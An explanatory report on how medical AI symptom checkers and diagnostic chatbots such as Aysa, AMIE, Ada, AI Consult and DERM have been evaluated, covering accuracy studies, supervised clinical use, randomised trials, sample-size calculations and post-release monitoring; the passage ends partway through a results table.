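Aysa put the correct diagnosis first for 97% of patients with vitiligo and 93.2% of those with acne, but for only two of the 20 with cancer. Its full list included the right cancer for only five of them. Because only 20 of the 700 patients had cancer, the app could have missed every cancer and still scored about 71% overall.

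The result for cancer is less alarming than it looks, however. Aysa called 76.9% of the basal cell carcinomas melanoma (which implies ten of 13 patients), and that wrong answer would still send most people to a doctor. Including the two correct answers, Aysa's first suggestion was a cancer for at least 12 of the 20 cancer patients.

Tibot scored much higher in an earlier test at the same clinic, but it had to choose among only 12 broad categories, such as "fungal infection" or "suspicious tumour". *Analyzing the Predictability of an Artificial Intelligence App (Tibot)* (Marri, Inamadar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the app's first answer was right for 80.6% of 600 patients. One of its top three answers was right for 96.1%, though three answers covered a quarter of the categories.

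Tibot put nine of 11 suspicious tumours (82%) in the right category, while Aysa scored 10% on cancers. Most of that gap comes from the scoring. Aysa would have scored at least 60% if it had needed only to suggest some kind of cancer, and with so few patients the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The Tibot study also had no biopsies to confirm the tumours, and it excluded patients whose condition needed further investigation, who are the most likely to have a lesion that is hard to judge. In an earlier study of 398 patients by Patil and colleagues, which included no suspicious tumours, Tibot's first answer was right only 60.7% of the time.

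## First supervised use with real patients

In Vijayapura, staff operated Aysa for the patients. In an early clinical study, patients use the tool themselves and see its answer while a clinician supervises.

The first supervised study with real patients is usually small and often has no comparison group, because researchers run it to find problems that could harm patients or ruin a larger trial. The chatbot may give dangerous advice, or the doctors may have no time to read its output. Too few eligible patients may volunteer for a larger trial to ever finish.

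DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022, lists what researchers should report at this stage, including a description of the people who used the tool, the tool's errors and their possible effect on care, how often users disagreed with the tool, and any change to the software during the study. The guideline mainly covers tools that advise clinicians, so researchers have to adapt it for a chatbot that talks to patients.

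### AMIE's tests with actors

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's experimental chatbot for medical consultations. Google first compared it with primary care doctors using a medical school exam format in which trained actors play patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports this comparison, which used 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors. It also did better on 30 of the 32 measures that specialists scored and 25 of the 26 that the actors scored.

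A later study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended the simulation to several visits per patient. AMIE's plans for tests and treatment were non-inferior to the doctors', and the doctors did not outperform it in any domain.

In the diagnostic tests, the doctors had to consult by text chat, which suits a chatbot much better than it suits them. The patients were played by actors, who know their script and don't get sicker if the advice is wrong.

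### The study in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's first use with real patients. The study ran between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. All the patients had already booked an "urgent care" visit, which at this practice means a prompt appointment for a new problem that is not an emergency.

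Up to five days before the visit, each patient chatted with AMIE by text from home. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised what it had gathered and invited corrections. It then listed possible diagnoses and, if the patient wanted them, next steps to raise with the doctor. A physician from the hospital watched the whole conversation through screen sharing, with camera and microphone off. Seven physicians took turns as supervisors, and their training told them to interrupt in any of four situations:

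- someone was at immediate risk of harming themselves or others
- the conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same video call and corrected any errors. The patient's doctor, who was never the supervisor, received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists reviewed the patient's record to decide on the final diagnosis.

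The team paused recruitment after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working. They then continued with the same protocol until 100 patients had completed a conversation. Two of the 100 missed their appointments but came to no harm. One no longer had symptoms, and the other was outside Massachusetts, so state law did not allow her video visit.

*The Lancet* published the final version in October 2026, with results for the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the visit. No supervisor stopped a conversation. The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and in the top seven in 90%. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the published version kept the preprint's 90% figure and its finding that the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

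### What the supervisors corrected

The supervisors could improve a conversation without stopping it. The preprint describes three occasions when they spoke up during or at the end of a chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's description of the patient's past surgery as upcoming. AMIE's underlying model had training data only up to January 2025, so it may have treated the date as earlier than it was.

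The published count is higher. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one conversation, and clinical information had to be added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a total of up to six conversations, presumably because the same conversation could count in both categories. Six in 98 is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 13%.

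For anyone thinking of releasing such a chatbot without a supervisor, the physicians' additions are more useful to know about than the number of stops. Some of the additions were probably minor, but a physician had to step in at least once to rule out an emergency and at least once to tell a patient when to go to hospital. These are two of the most important things a symptom checker has to do.

The debrief also made stops less likely, because a supervisor who noticed a mistake could correct it in person a few minutes later unless the danger was immediate. The study therefore tested AMIE together with a physician who spoke to every patient afterwards.

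The supervisors did not catch one possible harm. Hits Radio reports that a doctor later rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility, which made the patient anxious. Significant distress was one of the four criteria, but a supervisor can act only on distress that shows during the call, and a patient may hide it or start to worry only afterwards.

### What no stops in 98 conversations can show

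The true rate of stops could be above zero even though none occurred in 98 conversations. If each conversation independently has a probability p of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for n = 98.

| True rate of stops | Chance of none in 98 conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 3 in 100 | 5% |
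| 5 in 100 | 0.7% |

The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 98 conversations it gives 3/98, or 3.1%, and the exact calculation gives 3.0%. The study is good evidence that the chatbot needs stopping in fewer than one conversation out of 20, but a chatbot that needs stopping in one out of 100 would still have had better than a one in three chance of completing all 98 without being stopped.

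A rate of 3% would mean 3,000 stops in 100,000 conversations. To lower the upper limit to one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a stop, and to lower it to one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. The ten-patient pilot could exclude only rates above about 26%, so it tested the supervision but gave the team very little evidence about AMIE's safety.

Even the 3% upper limit assumes that supervisors recognise every conversation that ought to be stopped. If they recognise only half, the upper limit for dangerous conversations doubles to 6%. The 3% also assumes that all the patients used the same system, which they did not. AMIE had become slow after 50 conversations, so the team replaced its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, which is plausible, but only about half of the conversations tested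 the second model. Taken alone, 50 conversations with none stopped give an upper limit of about 6%.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues also point out that patients knew a physician was watching. They may have been less inclined to argue with AMIE or confront it with something they had read online. Such pushback can make a chatbot's answers less safe.

### Who was left out

The 3% limit applies only to people like those in the study, which left out many of the people who would use a symptom checker. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, so the study provides no data on how often AMIE would send home someone with a real emergency. Missed emergencies did the most to damage ChatGPT Health's reputation in the Mount Sinai test.

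The patients had also already decided to see a doctor and had an appointment within days. People at home often use a symptom checker to decide whether to see a doctor at all. A wrongly reassuring answer from AMIE would probably have done a participant little harm, because the supervisor and then the doctor would both have had a chance to correct it.

The team excluded mental health complaints because AMIE had not been validated for them, even in simulations, and known pregnancies because of constraints from the hospital's ethics board. These exclusions protected patients and were reasonable for a first study, but they were hard to enforce. Two people had already started chatting with AMIE when it emerged that one had a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem. In both cases, the reason recorded for the visit was not what the patient wanted to discuss. A released chatbot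 would have the same problem, since it could exclude pregnant users only if they mentioned the pregnancy.

Participants also had to be adults who were already patients of the practice, used its online portal and had English recorded as their main language. They needed a laptop or desktop because the supervisors relied on screen sharing. This requirement excluded people who had only a phone, and probably many older people. More than half of the practice's urgent visits during the study were by patients over 60, but only 39% of participants were known to be 50 or older. A mistake in the history is most likely to matter for older patients with several illnesses and medicines. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

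The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and the 98 patients in the analysis account for about 7% of them. Recruitment was slow, so halfway through the study the team raised the payment for taking part from $25 to $50. A larger trial with the same entry rules would need many more clinics or several years.

### Problems in the clinic

Of the 114 patients who started, 14 did not finish. Five stopped because the system failed, seven had technical trouble or departed from the protocol, and two had problems that the study excluded. Many others needed help with passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing before they could begin. Supervision caused most of these difficulties, so an ordinary release would avoid them, but any trial with live supervision would have them too.

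Getting the transcripts to doctors was difficult. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Doctors and nurse practitioners returned surveys for 60 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Some also complained that the transcripts arrived outside the time they set aside for preparation, so they had to review the same patient twice.

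Of the 44 visits where clinicians had read the transcript, they found it helpful in 33 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. The result is encouraging, but clinicians returned no survey for 38 visits, and those who thought little of the transcript may have been less likely to return one.

Schaekermann (2026) announced the *Lancet* paper for Google under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. In interviews, doctors said they built rapport faster and that patients arrived better prepared. However, the team interviewed only the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients, and the study had no comparison group of visits without AMIE. Google's earlier account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* by Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), is more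 careful and acknowledges that the study can't support numerical claims about benefit over the usual workflow.

Real patients were also less satisfied with AMIE than actors were. They gave it mostly good ratings, but fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four measures that both groups scored, including empathy.

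### Why the doctors were not an independent comparison

A panel of eight internists compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those the treating clinicians had written in the patients' records. Three of the eight rated each case, without being told which diagnoses and plans came from AMIE. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

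The clinicians had a large advantage because they could examine the patient and read years of medical records, while AMIE had only the chat. They could also read the chat, including AMIE's list of diagnoses. If AMIE suggested something a clinician would have missed, the clinician could add it, and the panel would credit both. A wrong suggestion could also have misled the clinician. Either way, the two sets of answers would become more alike, so their similar ratings are weak evidence that AMIE and the clinicians are equally good. The study also had no non-inferiority margin for this comparison, and with 98 patients a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

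Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam regard AMIE's weakness on cost and practicality as expected, given how little information it had. It makes sense for a chatbot that can't listen to a patient's chest to consider more possibilities and suggest more tests. This explanation is reasonable, but a chatbot used at home would lack the same information.

AMIE usually gave longer lists than the clinicians, so the researchers cut both to the length of the shorter one. That was fair, but it means the panel did not compare the full lists behind the 90% figure, and the preprint gives no equivalent figure for the doctors. The source of the lists was also only partly hidden. Raters guessed it in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance, although the preprint presents the 59% as reassuringly low.

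The 90% figure may be slightly too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgment of a clinician who could have seen AMIE's list. AMIE did somewhat better in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, though the unconfirmed cases may have been easier. Its accuracy was still high in the 46, so AMIE's influence on the clinicians can't explain most of the result. Two members of the panel that set the final diagnoses also judged whether AMIE's lists matched them, and they knew the lists were AMIE's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and one of those two panel members was a visiting researcher at Google during part of it.

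### Loosening the supervision

Having a physician watch every conversation from start to finish saves no time, so developers will eventually want a less time-consuming arrangement. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues describe several that others have tried. Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, answers patients directly, but a physician has to rate each reply within 15 minutes. In another design, which Google has tested only in simulations, AMIE takes the history but gives the patient no medical advice. It sends its diagnoses and plan to a physician, who decides what to tell the patient.

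The two arrangements guard against different dangers. A 15-minute delay is tolerable for a rash but could be too long for someone whose chest pain the chatbot has just labeled indigestion. Holding back the advice keeps the patient from seeing that mistake, but the patient has to wait for the physician, and someone with an emergency still needs to be told immediately.

The Boston study does not show which level of supervision is enough. Hits Radio quotes the researchers as saying the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". In the same report, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of General Practitioners, points out that a study in which every patient also spoke to a supervising doctor can't show how safe the chatbot would be without one. A cautious developer could loosen supervision in stages, and go back a stage if physicians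 start finding errors that they would previously have caught in time.

### Silent running

In silent running, a tool assesses live cases and researchers record its output, but neither patients nor their clinicians see it. The output therefore can't mislead anyone or influence the diagnosis that researchers later use to score the tool. Jahn and colleagues did something close to this in Basel when they kept SkinVision's ratings from both patients and dermatologists.

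Part of the AMIE study also ran silently. After each conversation, AMIE wrote a full plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers stored without showing it to the patient or the doctor. The panel later found these plans less practical and less cost-effective than the clinicians' own. Because the plans were hidden, the team found this weakness before it could lead to unnecessary scans. The test was not fully silent, however, because the clinicians could read AMIE's diagnoses, which may have influenced their own plans.

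A chatbot has to question the patient, so it can't run entirely silently. Researchers could still let it take the history but withhold the transcript and its diagnoses until the doctor had written down a list. That would give an independent comparison on the same patients, and AMIE's suggestions would not influence the final diagnosis. The chatbot's questions might still prompt patients to mention something new to their doctor, but that would influence the doctor much less than a list of seven diseases.

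Researchers would still need a stage in which people see the output. If they had hidden AMIE's diagnoses from patients and doctors in Boston, they would not have learned that a mention of cancer could frighten a patient, or that doctors often had no time to read the transcript.

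## What randomised trials have measured and what they would need to show

Every patient in the Boston study of AMIE used the chatbot, so nobody knows how they would have fared without it. A randomised controlled trial also includes a group without the tool, so it can measure whether the tool's users are diagnosed sooner, seek the right care and come to less harm. An accurate tool may make no difference to these outcomes if its users would have gone to the doctor anyway, or if they ignore its advice.

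Researchers assign participants to groups at random because people who choose to use a symptom checker differ from people who don't. They may be younger or more worried, and either could affect how soon they see a doctor. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between large groups, including differences that nobody thought to record. Many illnesses also clear up within days and a few get worse, so people change their plans whatever an app tells them. Because this happens in both groups, comparing them accounts for it.

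### Plans before and after using Ada

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,470 adults who used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Participants said where they planned to seek care, completed Ada's assessment, read its report and stated their plan again. The researchers then used CUF's records and an email survey to find out what the participants did. Three senior doctors, who did not know the participants' plans or Ada's advice, judged what level of care each case had needed.

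A third of participants changed their plan straight after the assessment. Among the 382 with enough information to judge, 29.8% had planned appropriate care before the assessment, 35.3% planned it immediately afterwards, and 64.4% received it. Most of the gain therefore came after people had read the advice, once the app had shown them buttons for booking a video consultation or a same-day appointment. More people planned to see a specialist after the assessment than before it, but many of them ended up in primary care, perhaps because it was easier to book.

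Part of the gain also came from how the researchers counted. They counted the 42 people who were unsure at the start as having no appropriate plan, but people could not be classed as unsure later, when the measure was the care they had received. Of those 42, 29 went on to receive appropriate care.

The paper's figures show an increase in emergency visits, although its discussion mentions a reduction. Of the 717 people whose original plan and later behaviour were both known, 13.4% had planned to seek emergency care and 21.2% did. Ada may have sent some people to hospital in time, and others may have gone because they got worse.

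The study had no control group, and Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much would have changed without the app. They also knew the actions of only 721 of the 1,470 participants. The study measured where people went for care and did not compare their recovery with anyone else's. Ada Health, which employed several of the researchers, nevertheless presents it as a new standard because it measured "outcomes".

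*Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* reports that 86% of 494 patients in a British GP's waiting room said using Ada would not have changed their decision about seeking care. These patients had already come to see a doctor, so they had less to decide than someone at home. In Portugal, a randomised trial could have given half the app's users both Ada and the booking buttons, and the other half only the buttons. Comparing the two groups would have shown the effect of Ada itself.

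### A trial in Berlin emergency care

*Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, though with a different aim. The trial enrolled 442 adults with less urgent complaints who had walked into two Berlin emergency departments or an out-of-hours practice. Half used Ada on a tablet while they waited, and staff gave the doctor a printout of its report. The other half received usual care. Ada's maker had no part in the trial.

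The main outcome was patients' satisfaction with their interaction with the doctor, scored from 0 to 100. The average was 78.5 with Ada and 80.8 without it, an estimated difference of −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −6.3 to 1.1). Ada also had no significant effect on anxiety or satisfaction with care.

Before the trial, the researchers decided that a difference of five points would matter to patients. The interval rules out an improvement that large but not an equal decline, so although the paper correctly reports that the trial found no negative effects, the trial was too small to exclude an important one. It also lost more patients from the Ada group (47 of 220) than from the control group (32 of 222).

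In the Ada group, 40% of patients said that the app had improved their interaction with the doctor and 2% said that it had worsened it, but the comparison with the control group showed no effect. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have reported these ratings as a success. One reason for the lack of effect may be that doctors had looked at Ada's report in only 60% of cases.

The trial did not test whether Ada sends people to the right place, because everyone in it had already chosen to go to an emergency service. It also did not test whether Ada prevents missed diagnoses.

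### Two Korean studies of AI-assisted skin diagnosis

Two studies from Seoul tested versions of the same skin algorithm as an aid for trainee doctors, but only the second was a proper randomised trial. In the first, *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, trainees examined 285 lesions that a patient or doctor suspected were cancer. For 144 of them, the trainee made a diagnosis, saw the algorithm's top three suggestions and could then change the diagnosis. This produced a statistically significant rise in accuracy, from 46.5% to 58.3%.

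For the other 141 lesions, trainees looked at the photographs again without AI. Their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.8%, so a second look may account for about half of the improvement in the AI group. The final accuracies of the two groups, 58.3% and 51.8%, did not differ significantly (p = 0.27). The paper concludes that the AI improved trainees' accuracy because the rise was significant in one group and not in the other. This is a common mistake, since showing that the AI helped more than a second look requires a significant difference between the groups.

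The trial also assigned patients to groups by odd or even ID number, so staff could have known in advance which group a patient would join. The groups differed from the start, because interns, who had the least experience and the most to gain from help, handled more of the cases in the AI group. The researchers acknowledge this and also that they did not calculate a sample size.

In the study, trainees changed their first diagnosis in 41 cases after seeing the advice. The new diagnosis was right in 29 cases and wrong in 12. Since the number of correct diagnoses rose by 17, the first diagnosis must have been right in all 12 cases where the new one was wrong.

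The second study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022), used true random allocation and a number of cases planned in advance. Trainees were right in 53.9% of 295 cases with the algorithm's help and 43.8% of 281 cases without it (p = 0.019). Almost all the improvement was among trainees from outside dermatology, who scored 54.7% with help and 30.7% without. Dermatology residents did not improve significantly. When none of the algorithm's top three suggestions was right, the trainees' accuracy fell by 12.2%.

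The trial provides good evidence that the algorithm helps inexperienced doctors name a lesion, but weak evidence that it prevents missed cancers. In *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*, a thesis on the same trial, Kim (2022) reports that trainees listed a cancer among their top three diagnoses for 84.2% of malignant lesions with the algorithm and 75.6% without it. These percentages imply only 38 cancers with the algorithm and 45 without, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the algorithm to 26 better. An attending dermatologist also examined every patient, so a trainee's mistake need not have affected anyone's treatment.

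Most other research on this question has used stored images. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, found 12 studies of clinicians working with AI. Eight were experiments with images, and four took place in clinical care. In a pooled analysis of ten of these studies, AI raised clinicians' sensitivity from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026) describes the Korean trial as still the only randomised trial that directly tested AI support for diagnosing skin tumours.

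### An LLM in Kenyan clinics

The Penda Health trial in Kenya measured patient outcomes, but the tool it tested advises clinicians rather than patients. Penda runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of medical training see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one.

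Penda first gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits from this period. Independent doctors who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse the results.

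Three of Penda's researchers then joined others to run a formal trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that had not cleared up. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

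After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had eight more failures than the control group.

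The adjustment was reasonable because the split between the AI and control groups differed by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw totals mix that difference with the effect of the tool. But a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit, so the trial is best read as inconclusive on that point.

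The quality of the notes improved more clearly. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. However, the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so the higher ratings may partly reflect better record-keeping. The researchers found no difference in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition.

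Clinicians also often disregarded some or all of the tool's advice. The reviewers rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% in full and another 57% in part. An accurate tool can't help patients much if clinicians override it or, as with Ada's reports in Berlin, don't read its output.

### How many people a trial would need

The outcome that matters most for a symptom checker is probably a serious illness that the user or a doctor misses. Suppose that 2% of people who seek advice have a serious diagnosis missed, and that a good tool would halve this to 1%. By the formula given earlier for user tests, an 80% chance of detecting the change means that each group needs

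n = 7.84 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

people, or about 4,600 in all. The result would then depend on around 46 missed diagnoses in one group and 23 in the other. The number of participants rises quickly if the outcome is rarer or the improvement smaller.

| Missed diagnoses without the tool | With the tool | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
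| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

These numbers hold only if researchers can follow everyone. If they lost half the participants, as happened in Portugal, they would have to enrol twice as many. Even then the result could be misleading, because people who recover quickly and people who go to another hospital are both easy to lose.

Breast screening gives an idea of how large these trials may need to be. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better measure of missed disease. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.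 If they affect two women in every 1,000, a trial would need about a million women for a good chance of confirming a 12% fall.

### Whom to randomise, and against what

Researchers can usually randomise individuals when testing an app that people use at home. Randomising patients is harder when the tool is for clinicians, because a doctor who has it for every second patient will learn from it and treat the others differently, a form of contamination between the groups. In the first Penda study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, so they seem to have learned from its warnings. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised clinicians.

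Even that leaves some contamination, because colleagues talk and share patients. The researchers excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so any control-group clinician who had used AI Consult during the rollout would have brought habits from it into the trial.

Randomising whole clinics keeps the groups further apart, but it makes a trial less efficient. Patients of the same clinic or clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less new information. The required sample size has to be multiplied by

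1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic or clinician and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Kenya, m was about 94. With a ρ of 0.01, the 2,300 people per group would become about 4,500, and with a ρ of 0.05 they would become about 13,000. Clinics see far more patients than a single clinician does, so the multiplier is usually larger still, and with only 16 clinics, chance could easily put the busiest or poorest ones in the same group.

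Contamination arises differently in trials of home symptom checkers, because anyone in the control group can open ChatGPT. The Berlin researchers excluded people who had already used a symptom checker for their complaint, but let control patients use their own phones. If a tool halves missed diagnoses from 2% to 1%, and 30% of the control group use something equally good, the control group's rate falls to 1.7%. The trial then needs about 4,300 people per group to detect the difference, instead of 2,300.

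Banning chatbots in the control group would avoid this, but few people would comply, and the trial would no longer reflect how people seek advice. As in a user test, the control group should do what it normally would, so that the trial measures what the new tool adds to the search engines, chatbots and telephone advice people already have. To claim that an app can replace a nurse helpline, a developer needs a control group that calls the helpline.

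A trial also has to measure the outcome that the developer claims to improve. The Oxford randomised study measured decisions about acted scenarios, not real illnesses. The trials in Berlin, Seoul and Nairobi involved real patients who had already come to a clinic or hospital. To test a home symptom checker, researchers would have to enrol people before they decide whether to seek care. They could search medical records a month or so later for serious illnesses. Doctors who don't know which group each person was in could then judge whether those illnesses were diagnosed late. Researchers should also count unnecessary visits. If the developer's aim is to reduce visits, the trial should set a non-inferiority margin for harm in advance, meaning the largest increase in harm that would be acceptable.

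### What SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI ask for

Two guidelines from 2020 list what researchers should disclose about a trial of an AI tool. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, written before the trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results. Both extend older guidelines for medical trials. Under both, researchers should name the exact version of the software and explain who operates it, what information it receives, what happens when that information is missing or poor, and how its output is meant to affect decisions. They should also analyse the tool's errors.

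The Korean trial shows why such details matter. According to Kim, the researchers fixed the algorithm in September 2020, two months before they enrolled the first patient, and the trainees chose which one to three photographs to upload. Readers therefore know that the result applies to one version of the software and to photographs selected by a doctor. For a chatbot, the equivalent details would include the model, its instructions, whether it can search the web and whether it remembers earlier conversations. If the company updates the model during the trial, the researchers should disclose the change and report results for each version.

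The guidelines mainly improve reporting. A trial could follow every item and still measure only satisfaction, and it could still be far too small.

### Whether every tool should need a trial

The most obvious objection to requiring a trial is cost. Bilal Mateen, one of the Kenya trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people, because failures are rare in primary care. AI Consult itself costs about four cents per patient. A small company with a rash app could not pay for a trial that large, so a strict rule might leave the market to a few large firms.

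Trials can be much cheaper when researchers use data that clinics already collect. Penda allocated AI Consult to half its clinicians as part of its own rollout, and Korom and colleagues studied the result mainly with routine records and follow-up calls. The largest chatbot companies also have many potential participants. A trial with 139,000 people would need fewer than one in 2,000 of those who ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Finding participants would be much easier than getting permission to check their medical records.

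Another objection is that models change faster than researchers can run and publish trials. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored the Kenya trial, announced the trial's launch in March 2025, and the results appeared in summer 2026, when GPT-4o was already an old model. Korom and colleagues name three more capable OpenAI models that were not yet available during their own study, though Penda had designed AI Consult to switch models easily.

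However, most of that delay had little to do with treating patients. Recruitment took 12 weeks. The researchers submitted the paper in December 2025, and the journal accepted it in June 2026. Publishing the main results as soon as they were ready would have saved months. Some findings also remain useful after the model is updated. If clinicians fully follow only one red alert in five, a more accurate model may not help much until they trust it more or the alerts become easier to act on. A developer could also keep a small random control group after each update to test the current version.

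The strongest argument against a general requirement is that waiting may harm people. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, and a clinical officer at Penda told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She said she would have diagnosed a four-month-old boy with a cold and sent him home, but AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a defect. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, who was not involved in the trial, thinks AI could do the most good by giving people timely access to care. Even a mediocre tool might be better than nothing for someone who can't reach a doctor.

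That argument assumes that the tool helps, which a trial is meant to test. The boy's story shows that AI Consult can catch a dangerous condition, but not how often it does so or how often its advice misleads someone. A trial also need not delay access for everyone. Most health systems cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once, so they can choose at random which clinics get it first and compare them with those still waiting.

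Whether a symptom checker needs a randomised trial should probably depend on what it tells people to do. An app that lists possible conditions and always recommends seeing a doctor can cause worry and wasted appointments, but user tests and monitoring may be enough to detect these harms. A tool that tells people they can safely stay at home, or takes the place of a nurse or doctor, could delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill. Its developer should have to show in a trial that such delays are no more common than with the care it replaces.

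## Approval, conditional use and monitoring after release

England's National Health Service (NHS) allows DERM, an AI tool for suspected skin cancer, to discharge patients from its urgent cancer pathway without a doctor looking at their pictures. Before that decision, Skin Analytics, the London company that makes DERM, supplied accuracy studies and records from hospitals already using the tool, but there had been no randomised trial.

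People can't use DERM at home. A GP first refers the patient, and a photographer or healthcare assistant takes pictures of the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. DERM then labels it as one of three cancers, as one of three less serious conditions that still need a doctor's attention, or as benign. It gives the most serious label whose cut-off the lesion crosses, even when a harmless diagnosis is more likely. A patient whose lesions are all benign can go home with advice on what changes to watch for.

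### DERM at two English hospitals

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes 14,500 cases at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. Skin Analytics funded the study and employed three of the researchers. In April 2022 the company replaced version A of DERM, the technology studied, with version B, which it expected to clear more benign lesions without missing more cancers. The table covers the 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome.

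| | Version A, Birmingham | Version A, West Suffolk | Version B, Birmingham | Version B, West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers labelled as cancer | 96.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Cancers, precancers and atypical moles referred | 93.4% | 94.9% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Benign lesions cleared | 49.4% | 40.7% | 73.4% | 70.1% |

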